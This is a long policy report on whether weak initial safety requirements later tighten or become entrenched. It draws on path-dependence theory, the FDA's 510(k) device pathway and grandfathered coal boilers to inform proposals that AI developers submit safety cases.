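# Whether weak initial safety requirements later tighten or become entrenched

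## What it means for a safety requirement to tighten, persist or drift

Governments often begin to regulate a hazard before anyone knows how to control it well. They adopt a requirement that their own officials consider weak and expect a later government to strengthen it. Some of these requirements became strict within a few years, while others remained in place for decades after the responsible agency called them inadequate. Examples come from medical devices, power plants, workplace chemicals, nuclear reactors, banking, air quality and environmental treaties. This history is relevant to whether a government should require developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to submit safety cases now, expecting poor ones, in the hope that the requirement improves.

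A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry was the first to use the method formally, in 1965, and that carmakers, health services and the builders of high-rise housing later adopted it. The AI developers Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024.

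In an invented example, a developer writes a safety case for offering a model to the public through a website. Its main claim is that the service will not help an amateur make a chemical weapon. Two smaller claims support this one: a filter stops requests for such help, and staff would notice within an hour if somebody got around the filter. The evidence is 5,000 attempts by hired testers to defeat the filter and the record of a drill. The developer also needs an argument connecting this evidence to the claims, which might include an explanation of why the testers were at least as skilled and persistent as the amateurs. If the developer later wants to let people download the model, it needs a new safety case because the setting has changed.

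The hope is that an early requirement will tighten as developers and regulators gain practice with it. Developers who have to write a safety case find out which of their claims they cannot support, and some will run the missing tests. Officials who have to read safety cases learn to tell sound arguments from weak ones. After a few rounds, both sides have past cases to draw on, including some that events have proved wrong, and the regulator can use them to justify a stricter requirement.

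The fear is that a weak initial requirement will become permanent. A regulator that accepts a poor safety case in the first year gives every later applicant a model to copy. Companies hire staff and buy software to suit the accepted format, so a stricter one then looks like an unfair change of terms. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues apply to safety cases that merely confirm what their writers set out to show. They also object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to change with the system it describes.

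### Level, coverage and proof

A regime's first requirement is the baseline for measuring later change. A requirement can change in its level, its coverage or its proof. Level is how much protection it demands, such as the highest concentration of a chemical that a factory may allow in its air. Coverage is whom or what it binds. Proof is the evidence of compliance that the regulator accepts, which can range from an independent laboratory's measurements to a signed statement. US law lets the makers of many medical devices compare a new product with an older, legally marketed one, called the predicate. Banking rules let some banks use their own risk models, called internal models, to set the requirement they must meet.

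For AI safety cases, the level would be how low the developer must show the risk to be, and proof would be the kinds of test and argument that count. Coverage would include which developers, models and stages of a system's life the requirement applies to. Feakins and colleagues complain that most work on AI safety cases concentrates on the decision to deploy, whereas older industries maintain a safety case from early design until they retire the system. A law that copied the current AI work would therefore start with narrow coverage, even if its tests were demanding.

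A requirement tightens when a change raises its level, widens its coverage or demands stronger proof. Rollback is the deliberate weakening of a requirement that a government had earlier tightened. A baseline is entrenched when it persists after the responsible body, or most experts, regard it as inadequate. Officials may hold that view on the day they adopt the baseline, so entrenchment is a matter of degree, measured by the number of years the baseline lasts after that judgement. A requirement drifts when it protects people less because the hazard or the knowledge has changed while the text has not. A rule can drift unnoticed for years without being entrenched, because nobody has yet judged it inadequate. A rule can also be entrenched without drifting, if it was too weak from the start and neither the hazard nor the knowledge has changed.

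One amendment can tighten a rule in one respect and loosen it in another. Suppose a country limits a solvent to 100 parts per million in the air of every workplace, a million people work with it, and employers must use air samples to prove compliance. The government then halves the limit to 50, exempts small firms, which employ 400,000 of these workers, and lets the remaining firms submit calculations instead of samples. The limit is stricter, but the rule covers fewer workers and requires weaker proof. Someone who looked only at the limit would conclude that protection had doubled. Assume that all the workers breathed air at 100 before the change, and that concentrations in the remaining firms fall to 50. If concentrations in the exempt firms rise to 150, the average across all workers falls to 90. If they rise to 200, the average rises to 110, which is worse than before the amendment. If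 the remaining firms' calculations underestimated concentrations, their air could exceed 50 and both averages would be higher.

### Path dependence, the ratchet and drift

As a first guess, the theory of path dependence suggests that a weak baseline will persist, while the idea of a regulatory ratchet suggests that it will tighten.

Path dependence entered economics through the study of competing technologies. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Drivers scatter at first, but once one side gets well ahead by chance, everyone has a reason to join it. The island ends up with a rule of the road that nobody chose and that may not be the better one. In his formal model, buyers arrive in random order, some naturally preferring technology A and others B, and each technology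 becomes more valuable with every adoption. If the natural preference is worth 10 units and each earlier adoption adds 1, then once B leads by more than 10 adoptions, even buyers who naturally prefer A choose B, and every later choice adds to B's lead. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that chance events can lock an economy into a path that is not necessarily efficient and that ordinary taxes or subsidies do not easily change.

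The political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to laws and institutions in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). He uses "path dependence" narrowly, to mean that the cost of switching to a once-plausible alternative rises over time. He took from Arthur four conditions that produce this effect, and a safety requirement can meet all of them. Set-up costs are large when firms must build laboratories or redesign products. Learning makes the familiar procedure cheaper each year. Coordination makes it more valuable as insurers, customers and foreign regulators come to rely on the same certificate. Expectations matter because firms invest in whatever standard they think will last. The learning condition is awkward for supporters of early AI safety cases, because the learning they count on to improve the requirement can also help entrench it.

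Pierson argued that politics is harder to change than markets. Political results have no price, so mistakes are hard to see and harder to trace to a cause. An agency that performs badly does not lose customers to a rival. Legislators often make rules difficult to change on purpose, to bind their successors. Politicians also have short time horizons. Pierson recounts that in 1981 David Stockman, the US budget director, refused to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in [the year] 2010". Those in office now bear the burden of a change, while the benefits usually come later and go to others.

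The theory has had critics from the start. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis held that avoidable lock-in is rare in markets because investors profit from backing the better option. Pierson replied that nobody can patent a better institution. He conceded that governments can sometimes move everyone to a new path at once, as Britain did with metric units, but thought this much less likely where switching is expensive. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, observed that the term had spread to almost any process in which someone could claim increasing returns. Studies of regulation should heed this warning, since an old rule may survive because it works or because nobody has looked at it. Calling a rule path dependent requires showing that it became harder to replace, and which investments or habits made it so.

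The ratchet theory starts from the observation that governments add rules far more readily than they remove them. DeLong's *Repealing Rules* says US regulation had "tended to be a one-way ratchet" for almost fifty years, because officials nearly always debated whether to add controls and only rarely whether to drop any. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Pitching Retrospective Review as a Cure for Regulatory Accumulation* puts the federal code at more than 175,000 pages, with thousands of new rules a year and few removals. Both present this as a problem of too much regulation, though someone worried about weak initial requirements might see it as good news.

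The number of rules is a poor guide to their strength, however. A code can double in length while every old limit keeps its original value, because the new pages deal with new substances or industries. The ratchet theory and path dependence can therefore both hold for the same agency, with coverage growing while existing limits stay the same. In the stricter sense, a ratchet is an arrangement that makes tightening easier than loosening, such as a law that allows amendments only to tighten a rule. Slow procedure is not a ratchet in this sense, because public comment periods and cost-benefit reviews obstruct the tightening of a rule as well as its repeal. Critics tend to overlook a benefit of these procedures: firms have more reason to invest in compliance when they trust a rule to last.

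Both theories look mainly at changes in the rules themselves. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, drew attention to changes in a policy's effects that occur without significant changes in its structure, which he called drift. His main example is a US pensions law of 1974, in which a little-noticed clause exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation. Companies moved to such plans in large numbers, and the states lost much of their power to extend health coverage. After that, employers only had to block amendments to the clause, which they did fairly easily. Drift can therefore be a political strategy as well as an oversight.

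Hacker described drift as one of four kinds of change. He related all four to the difficulty of passing new law and the difficulty of conversion, his term for putting an existing policy to a new use.

| | Existing policy is hard to convert | Existing policy is easy to convert |
|---|---|---|
| **New law is hard to pass** | Drift: the text stays and its effects change | Conversion: those who run the policy turn it to other ends |
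| **New law is easy to pass** | Layering: a new policy goes on top of the old one | Revision: the legislature reforms, replaces or repeals the policy |

In safety regulation, conversion would include cases where an agency reads an old, vague duty more strictly than its drafters did. An agency free to do this may be able to tighten requirements without a new statute.

Drift is not always permanent. In *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, Galvin and Hacker (2020) argue that drift is most likely where parties are polarised, many actors can block a change and a law does not update automatically, but that it also harms people who then organise against it. Of the four areas of US policy they followed, drift ended in major legislation in health care and welfare, but not in labour law and disability insurance. Under their definition, a policy can also become more generous by drifting, whereas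 drift in a safety requirement means lost protection.

### A simple model of when revision pays

A simple algebraic model shows how growing harm and growing attachment to a rule work against each other. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates. The model begins with a rule that matches the knowledge of its day. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) describes how science, technology and costs then tend to change, and assumptions that were once reasonable lose their support.

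Let the gap between rule and knowledge grow by *g* units a year, and let each unit of gap cost society *h* a year in avoidable harm. After *t* years the gap is *gt* and the harm runs at *hgt* a year. A revision in year *t* removes that stream of harm for good. (New gaps open afterwards with or without the revision, so they do not affect the comparison.) At a discount rate *r*, a permanent yearly saving of *hgt* is worth *hgt/r* today. The revision itself costs *C + kt*. Here *C* is the fixed cost of making a rule, which includes studies, hearings and lawsuits, and *k* is the yearly growth of the investment and interests that build up around the old rule. Revision pays once the benefit exceeds the cost, that is, once

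(*hg/r* − *k*) × *t* > *C*.

If *hg* is $2 million and *r* is 0.05, each year of delay adds $2 million to the yearly harm, and *hg/r* is $40 million. With *C* at $200 million and *k* at $20 million, a revision breaks even in year 10, when the harm of $20 million a year is worth $400 million (20/0.05) and a revision costs the same amount (200 + 10 × 20). The break-even points for other values are below.

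| Yearly growth of attachment to the old rule (*k*) | Break-even with *C* = 200 | Break-even with *C* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 35 | 40 years | 10 years |
| 40 | never | never |
| 45 | never | never |

A cheaper procedure brings revision forward a good deal when *k* is small and changes nothing when *k* is 40 or more. In the bottom row, the harm grows every year but the cost of replacing the rule grows faster, so revision never pays even if everybody agrees that the rule is inadequate. With *k* = 35 and *C* = 200, revision eventually pays, but by year 40 the public has borne 1,600 million dollars of harm before discounting, compared with 100 million in the ten-year case.

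Officials with the short horizons Pierson describes would discount the future more heavily. At a discount rate of 10 percent instead of 5, *hg/r* falls from 40 to 20, and even the easiest row of the table becomes "never". A faster-moving hazard has the opposite effect. If *hg* doubles to 4 and the discount rate stays at 5 percent, *hg/r* rises to 80, and the case of *k* = 45, which previously never broke even, does so in less than six years. For AI, the result depends on both how fast the hazard changes and how fast investment builds up around a rule, because the systems change quickly but a fast-growing industry can also build up that investment quickly.

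Several common legal devices affect these terms. A review clause, which is a legal duty to re-examine a requirement by a set date, lowers *C* because the decision to start the work has already been made. Under a sunset clause, a rule expires on a set date unless the government renews it, so those who want to keep the rule must act. Regulator capacity, meaning the legal authority, information, staff and political backing needed to revise and enforce a rule, also mostly affects *C*. Grandfathering exempts existing products or installations, which avoids much of *kt* but leaves them under the old requirement. Backfitting applies the new requirement to installations already licensed or operating, and incurs *kt* in full.

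The model's most important omission is that the people who bear the harm are not the people who decide. It adds up costs and benefits as if one person received them all. In practice, workers or patients suffer the harm, firms pay for compliance, and an official who proposes a revision faces lawsuits and angry legislators. A revision can therefore benefit society overall and still leave everyone with the power to start it worse off. A related problem is that the term *k* combines the expense of new equipment with the resistance of firms that profit from the old rule. An economist would count only the expense as a cost to society, but either can stop a revision.

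Knowledge also seldom grows at a steady rate, and regulators do not know *g* or *h* when they decide. They often learn of the gap from an incident shock, an accident or scandal that suddenly raises political demand for stricter rules. McCray and colleagues note that rules often change after they have visibly failed to prevent a calamity. Such a shock can make revision politically easier for a while, even if the underlying harm has not changed.

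### The selection problem

Counting well-known cases cannot show how often weak baselines tighten, because people remember those cases for their outcome. A limit that stands for fifty years while people fall ill leads to inquiries and books, while one that an agency quietly makes stricter after six years leaves little record beyond a notice in an official journal.

The distortion can be large. Suppose that governments adopted 1,000 weak baselines, of which 700 tightened within twenty years and 300 did not. If scholars cover 1% of the baselines that tightened and 10% of those that did not, the literature will contain 7 cases of tightening and 30 of entrenchment. A reader would conclude that about 80% of weak baselines become entrenched, when the true share is 30%. The literature can also overstate how often baselines tighten, because dramatic reforms attract attention too. Pierson remarks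 that fundamental reforms in settled political systems do so "precisely because they are so rare".

Careful scholars also choose cases by outcome, often for good reasons. Galvin and Hacker state that all four of their main cases involve drift, which suits a study of drift's effects but cannot show how common drift is. McCray and colleagues drew their 32 US review initiatives partly from an older survey and partly from suggestions they requested from lawyers and officials, so their sample is not random either.

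Selected cases can still show how a baseline came to persist or change, including who invested in it, who blocked a revision and what a court decided. Comparing two rules within a single case helps further, for example when the same agency adopted both under the same statute and only one tightened. Complete lists, such as every limit an agency adopted on one day, come closest to showing how often each outcome occurs, because nobody picked the entries for how they turned out. However, even a complete list covers only one agency and one kind of hazard.

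## Approval by comparison with an older product: the FDA's 510(k) pathway

Most new medical devices in the United States reach patients after their makers compare them with devices already on sale. The procedure is called 510(k), after a section of the federal drug and device law. Congress created it in 1976 as a temporary arrangement, and fifty years later it is still the main route to market. The pathway is unusually well documented because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a database of every device it clears this way. Researchers can count what happened to tens of thousands of products as well as study the best-known failures.

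### A provision for the transition

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 required FDA to sort every existing type of device into three classes. Shapiro (2014), a Washington lawyer, describes the plan in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a history and defence of the pathway. Makers of Class I devices would follow general rules on registration and good manufacturing. Class II devices would also have to meet performance standards that FDA would write. Class III devices would need premarket approval, for which the maker submits evidence that the device itself is safe and effective. Any new type of device would start in Class III and stay there unless FDA agreed to move it.

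This plan would have been unfair to new competitors during the changeover. A firm that had sold a device in 1975 could keep selling it while FDA classified devices, but a rival with a near-copy in 1977 would have needed full approval. Congress therefore let a new device onto the market if it was "substantially equivalent" to one sold before the law, under whatever controls applied to the older device. The rival only had to notify FDA 90 days before selling it. The House committee responsible for the bill had close copies in mind, and wrote in its report that devices with new materials, designs or energy sources should go automatically into Class III.

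Little else in the plan worked. FDA took 14 years to classify the existing devices and wrote almost no performance standards. Meanwhile, firms used the equivalence provision for more and more products, although the statute did not define equivalence and FDA published a working definition only in 1986. In fiscal 2013, FDA cleared 2,895 devices through 510(k) and granted 44 premarket approvals. Officials had turned a transitional provision into the main system without a new statute, a kind of change Hacker calls conversion. Shapiro blames Congress for this because it overestimated how much of the industry one agency could direct.

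### How FDA decides

The statute now defines the decision in some detail, and the FDA's draft guidance, *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), sets out the steps. In a hypothetical example, a company wants to sell a hospital pump that delivers drugs into a vein. The pump has a new kind of battery and a touch screen.

1. **Predicate.** The company names an older pump for comparison. It may choose a device that was legally on sale before 28 May 1976, one that FDA has moved out of Class III, or one that FDA has already cleared through 510(k).
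2. **Intended use.** FDA checks that both pumps have the same intended use. A pump that feeds patients through a stomach tube would not qualify as the predicate.
3. **Technological differences.** FDA asks whether any new features raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The battery probably does not, since the older pump could also lose power or overheat. Software that chose the dose by itself probably would, and the company would then have to find another route to market.
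4. **Performance data.** FDA reviews the company's test methods and results to decide whether the new pump is as safe and effective as the predicate. Laboratory tests of battery life and flow rate might be enough. FDA can ask for data from patients but often does not.

If FDA is satisfied, it issues an order and the company may start selling. The company never has to show how safe the pump is in absolute terms. It also chooses the predicate, so unless FDA has adopted extra requirements for that type of device, a new product only has to be as safe as the least safe predicate its maker can lawfully cite.

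The law excludes few older devices as predicates. A device cannot be a predicate if the FDA took it off the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. But a device that its maker recalled voluntarily can still be one, as Infection Control Today points out, and makers start almost all recalls themselves.

### How small differences add up

Each cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next, so a product may be linked to the original by a long chain of comparisons. Suppose that an implant sold in 1975 failed in 2% of patients within ten years, though nobody had measured this, and that each later model fails 10% more often than the one before it. The second model's failure rate is then 2.2%. By the usual statistical conventions, a trial would need about 80,000 patients in each group to detect that difference reliably, and no maker would run one. After ten such steps the failure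 rate is 5.2%, more than two and a half times the original. A trial comparing the newest model directly with the first would need only about 530 patients in each group, but the law does not require that comparison. Small undetected changes could also make the implants steadily better, and the paperwork would not distinguish the two cases. The same calculation would apply to an AI developer that defended each new model by comparison with the last.

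The best-known chain of predicates belongs to the ASR, a metal-on-metal hip implant. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced its predicates, and the predicates of those predicates, to 95 different devices. According to Ardaugh and colleagues, many of these had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some because of poor results. A maker can also cite several predicates at once to combine their features, so a new joint may contain parts that no patient has ever received together.

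The ASR's faults appeared after patients had received it. In a passage reproduced by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, the three researchers say that the Australian joint registry showed a high rate of repeat surgery after nine months, and that the rate then rose sharply. They argue that a clinical trial might have found the problem before the implant went on sale.

Surgical mesh, which supports weakened tissue, has a similar family tree. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* identifies 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two of them predate the 1976 law, so FDA's website holds no evidence about their safety. The legally required summary was missing for six others. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and none contained clinical data. These gaps prevent outsiders from checking whether the chain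 started from a safe product. The meshes may still have been tested, because their makers may have sent FDA information that isn't public.

The hip case is weaker evidence against equivalence than it first appears. Shapiro lists one kind of metal-on-metal hip among about two dozen high-risk device types that predated the 1976 law and were still entering the market through 510(k) in 2014. Under the original plan, FDA would long before then have required premarket approval for these types or moved them to a lower class. The problem was partly that their classification had not been finished, and Shapiro considers them irrelevant to whether comparison suits moderate-risk products.

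### Attempts at reform

Congress's main revision, the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, made the temporary pathway permanent. It wrote FDA's working definition of equivalence into law and confirmed that the agency could demand clinical data. It also let makers cite newer predicates without tracing them back to 1976, and made performance standards for Class II devices optional. Congress told FDA to decide by 1996 which old Class III device types needed premarket approval, but FDA missed that deadline by many years. According to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, Congress's audit office counted 342 510(k) submissions for Class III devices between 2003 and 2007, and FDA cleared 228 of them.

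FDA then asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, to review the pathway. In 2011 the institute concluded that substantial equivalence cannot ensure that devices are safe and effective, and recommended replacing the pathway. When Congress amended device law the following year, it kept substantial equivalence but let FDA reclassify a type of device by administrative order, which is quicker than writing a regulation.

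In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of newly cleared devices that relied on old predicates, starting with predicates more than ten years old, to push makers towards newer ones. It dropped the idea after reading the public comments, explaining that an older implant may have a long record of safe use, whereas a recent predicate is better for software because protection against hackers changes quickly. The FDA did complete a related change despite objections from industry. Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway* describes an optional route in which makers show that a device meets agreed technical standards instead of comparing it directly with a predicate.

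FDA tried again in September 2023 with three draft guidance documents, covering the choice of predicate, the evidence for implants, and the use of clinical data. The predicate draft recommends older devices that were tested by well-established methods, have performed as expected in use, and have no unresolved safety problems or recalls for faulty design. Under the draft, makers should follow this advice "whenever possible", and a maker with no better predicate should explain how the new device avoids the old one's faults. The draft also states that it does not change the legal standard.

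Even this met strong opposition. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances*, reports that the manufacturer Abbott and the industry association AdvaMed asked FDA to withdraw all three draft guidances. Abbott argued that FDA was using guidance to create new requirements for an established pathway. AdvaMed added that withdrawing them would help carry out President Trump's order to remove ten rules or guidance documents for each new one.

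The three drafts were still unfinished when FDA published *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* (2025). It places them on the "Under Construction" list, below two lists of documents that FDA intended to publish that year. FDA works on the "Under Construction" documents "as resources permit". RAPS's *Tarver* reports that the device centre is rehiring after job cuts in 2025, so this is a real restriction. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the top priorities for fiscal 2027 include AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

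FDA usually moves faster. It finalised, withdrew, reissued or reopened 106 of the 118 drafts from fiscal years 2016 to 2022 within three years of the end of the comment period. The predicate draft, which had a 90-day comment period, will reach that three-year point in December 2026.

Most of these efforts relied on guidance, which binds neither FDA nor the makers. The more far-reaching changes need a statute.

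| Change | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Recommend better predicates or say when clinical data are useful | FDA, through guidance |
| Offer an optional route based on technical standards | FDA, through guidance |
| Move a type of device into a different class | FDA, through an order |
| Bar voluntarily recalled devices from serving as predicates | Congress |
| Replace comparison with direct proof of safety | Congress |

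Every five years, Congress renews the fees that device makers pay for FDA's reviews, which gives it a regular occasion to act. However, FDA and the industry negotiate an agreement for each renewal, and these agreements deal largely with speed. MedTech Dive reports that in the current one, FDA promised to cut the average time for a 510(k) decision from 128 days in 2023 to 112 in 2027. Holland & Knight's *FDA Releases Draft Commitments Letter For Medical Devices Review, Public Meeting Scheduled* (2026) says the next agreement must reach Congress by 15 January 2027.

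### Recalls and the choice of predicate

Two studies published in *JAMA* in January 2023 tested whether a predicate's safety problems carry over to the new device. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that were under a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. FDA reserves Class I for faults that are likely to cause serious harm or death. The study reported that 44.1% of the devices had predicates with Class I recalls of their own.

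That percentage covers only the 127 devices, out of 156, whose predicates the researchers could find, according to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*. Of these, 56 had a recalled predicate. The share of all 156 would be 36% if none of the other 29 had a recalled predicate, and 54% if all of them did.

Kadakia and colleagues also compared later devices, because a sample of only recalled devices cannot show how risky a recalled predicate is. Those with recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to undergo a Class I recall as those with recall-free predicates, according to a passage quoted in Becker's Hospital Review. Part of that gap may come from the type of product. A ventilator's predicate is usually another ventilator, and if ventilators are hard to make safely, both will be recalled more often even if the newer one inherited no particular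 flaw. Kadakia and colleagues called for safeguards against questionable predicates, and a press release on ScienceBlog says that closing this loophole would take an act of Congress.

In a second, much larger study, *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) used a program to extract predicates from the public files of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) had undergone a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. Devices with three or more predicates under recall when they were cleared were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices with none. Only 0.8% of the sample, around 280 devices, had three or more such predicates, and the plausible range for the difference runs from 2.8 to 15.8 points.

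Everhart and colleagues also found that older predicates were associated with fewer recalls. When the newest predicate a maker cited was older by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread), the probability of recall was 0.78 percentage points lower. The difference is small, but it runs against the idea behind FDA's 2018 plan. An old predicate may belong to a settled technology, and its faults have had time to emerge. Most makers choose fairly recent predicates anyway; the newest one cited was 3.6 years old on average. At that interval, a chain from 2018 back to 1976 would have about a dozen links. Citing an old device directly would shorten the chain and leave fewer places for small errors to build up.

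Recalls are a poor measure of safety, though. Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at a law firm, told Schmitt (2023) in *Expert* that correcting a product without withdrawing it also counts as a recall. A careful firm may therefore have more recalls than a careless one. Some recalls result from later changes to the product, which a review before sale could not have caught. A device that is safe but ineffective may never be recalled. Recall rates also differ by field. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* that 6.2% of plastic surgery devices and 11.4% of other 510(k) devices had been recalled.

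A simple comparison of recall rates can be misleading, as the record of devices with full premarket approval shows. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports on a study of 193 high-risk devices that FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 (35.2%) had undergone a serious recall, and 20 (10.4%) a Class I recall. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* compares premarket approval with 510(k) from 2008 to 2017. The probability of a recall within nine years was 32.0% after premarket approval and 12.6% after 510(k). For Class I recalls, it was 5.8% and 0.9%.

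FDA requires the stricter review for products such as life-supporting implants, which can do more harm when they fail, so these figures do not mean that the review makes devices more dangerous. But the figures do undermine a popular argument against 510(k). Critics cite a finding that 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009, or 71%, involved devices cleared through the pathway. About 98% of the devices that FDA reviews before sale go through 510(k), so 71% is less than their proportionate share.

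Premarket approval can itself rest on thin evidence. The main studies behind the 193 approvals typically followed patients for only six to nine months, but half of the recalls came more than 2.6 years after approval. Class I recalls later affected 33.3% of devices whose main study had no comparison group and 6.3% of those whose main study followed a comparison group at the same time. There were only 20 such recalls, so this difference is weak support for the view that better evidence before sale prevents harm. The researchers found few other consistent predictors and put more weight on monitoring devices after sale.

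### The case for the pathway and the form its entrenchment took

Shapiro defends the pathway by arguing that comparison suits moderate-risk products and that full approval could never cover them all. At 2013 volumes, sending every 510(k) device through premarket approval would have meant about 66 times as many approvals. He also argues that the pathway has grown more demanding. A maker once had only to give 90 days' notice but must now wait for FDA's order, and FDA may require clinical data. When he searched in 2014 for FDA's special requirements for Class II devices, he found 481 draft and final guidance documents. Much of this is tightening, in that makers must supply stronger proof, and FDA achieved a good deal of it without new legislation.

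However, the kind of proof required has not changed. A maker can supply more and better data, but still has to use them to show that the device is as good as an older one. According to the Institute of Medicine's assessment, this form of proof has been entrenched since at least 2011. The FDA has never adopted that assessment, and Shapiro rejects it, so whether to call it entrenched depends on how much weight one gives to the institute's view.

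The 510(k) pathway spread from near-copies of old products to most devices that need review, then shrank when a 1997 law exempted most Class I devices. The old Class III types are the clearest case of entrenchment in the pathway's history, because Congress had said they should not stay in it. Some stayed for 38 years, mainly because FDA worked through the classification slowly. FDA began to clear the backlog steadily only after the audit office criticised it in 2009.

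The required level of safety is harder to judge. It has moved since 1976 as the predicates have changed, but the comparison does not require it to rise when better devices appear. Recall data cannot show whether patients are better or worse protected than they were, and few of the implants in the long chains were ever tested directly against the first implant in their chain.

Replacing the comparison also gets harder every year, much as Pierson's theory predicts. Each clearance adds another possible predicate, and firms plan their products and tests around the predicates they know. If Congress required direct proof of safety, it would also have to decide whether the tens of thousands of devices already on sale should meet the new requirement.

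## Exempting what already exists: grandfathered plants, chemicals and aircraft designs

A government that tightens a requirement can grandfather existing products and installations, so that only new units face the stricter rule. Unlike a weak rule left unchanged for everybody, this exemption gives owners a reason to prefer old units, because they become relatively cheap to keep. The stricter rule also misses most of the hazard at first, because nearly every unit is an old one when it takes effect.

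### New source bias

A costly rule for new units keeps old ones in service longer and increases their use, an effect economists call new source bias. For example, an ageing coal boiler might cost $45 million a year to run, rising by $1 million each year as it wears. A new boiler would cost $50 million a year, including construction, so the owner would replace the old one after five years. If a rule added $10 million a year for pollution controls on new boilers only, the owner would wait fifteen years. If old boilers also had to have controls, at $12 million a year, the owner would replace this one after three years.

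The delay can make the air dirtier for a time. Suppose the old boiler emits 10 units of pollution a year, a new one without controls 7, and a new one with controls 1. The rule for new boilers raises pollution by 3 units a year during the ten extra years and lowers it by 6 a year afterwards, so it takes another five years after that to offset the extra pollution. The old boiler may also run for more hours each year, because controls cost money to operate and electricity companies use their cheapest plants first.

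*The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviewed the evidence that this happens in practice. One study it describes estimated that the 1981 US emission standards for new cars cut sales by 2% to 5% over five years because drivers kept older cars. Carbon monoxide emissions rose by about 1% over the first four years, but by 1990 they were 4.5% lower than they would have been without the standards. Stavins expects the problem to be worse where equipment lasts longer, as power plants do, and where each generation is much cleaner than the last.

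### New Source Review and the coal plants that stayed open

The Clean Air Act of 1970 limited the sulphur dioxide that new coal boilers could emit per unit of heat. Sulphur dioxide damages lungs and causes acid rain. In 1977 Congress added a stricter programme, New Source Review. Large new boilers at power companies had to meet the old limit and also remove up to 90% of the sulphur dioxide their coal would otherwise have released. An owner could meet the old limit by buying low-sulphur coal, but the removal rule effectively required a scrubber, a device that strips the gas from the exhaust. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that a scrubber for a 100-megawatt boiler cost $25 million to $150 million to install and up to $2 million a year to run. The owner also needed a permit, which took an average of 16 months for new coal boilers between 2002 and 2014.

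Boilers whose construction had begun before 18 September 1978 were exempt. Congress expected the exemption to matter less each year, because engineers thought a coal plant lasted about 30 years. The working paper *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) cites Senator Howard Baker, who expected most of the 200 coal plants then over 20 years old to close within 5 to 20 years. More than 40% of the coal boilers active in 1977 were still operating in 2018. By 2012, more than three-quarters of US coal capacity had been in service for over 30 years, and nearly a fifth for over 50, according to *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* (The Regulatory Review, 2016).

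The boilers' long lives do not prove that the exemption prolonged them, since the engineers may have underestimated how long the boilers would last. In the working paper's data, exempt boilers ran less and were more likely to have retired than regulated ones, as one would expect of older machines, so a simple comparison cannot isolate the exemption's effect. Bialek and colleagues therefore adjusted for age, size, location, ownership and other pollution rules. They could partly separate age from exemption because smaller industrial boilers came under the programme only in 1984 or 1989. They also compiled each state's sulphur rules, since some states had regulated old plants themselves. Their full dataset covered 1,238 boilers at 429 plants between 1985 and 2017.

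In the published version of *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) found that the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. It also added around 1,150 hours (48 days) to each boiler's annual operating time. The extra sulphur dioxide caused damage of up to $2.5 billion a year. The retirement result implies that about 4% of these boilers would have retired each year without the exemption, compared with 1.6% with it. If those rates stayed constant for 30 years, 62% of the boilers would survive with the exemption and 29% without it.

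The working paper, since superseded by the published version, gave very different figures of 1.5 percentage points for the effect on retirement, about 800 hours for the effect on running time and up to $65 billion a year for the damage. In the published version, both effects are larger but the damage estimate is more than nine-tenths lower, so the size of the harm is much less certain than the change in owners' behaviour. The comparison also cannot fully remove differences in technology between old and new boilers. The working paper argues that this probably hides part of the effect on retirement, because newer boilers were more efficient and their owners had more reason to keep them.

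In *Plant Vintages, Grandfathering, and Environmental Policy*, Heutel (2010) modeled how a boiler's owner decides each year whether to replace it, whether to add a scrubber, which coal to burn and how hard to run it. Replacing the boiler forfeits the exemption. Heutel fitted the model to data from 1985 to 1995. At the start of that period, 87% of boilers were exempt from the 1970 standards. Heutel then used the model to simulate other policies. In the simulation, ending the exemption in 1985 cut 1995 emissions by about 60%, as owners scrapped 350 more boilers in the first year.

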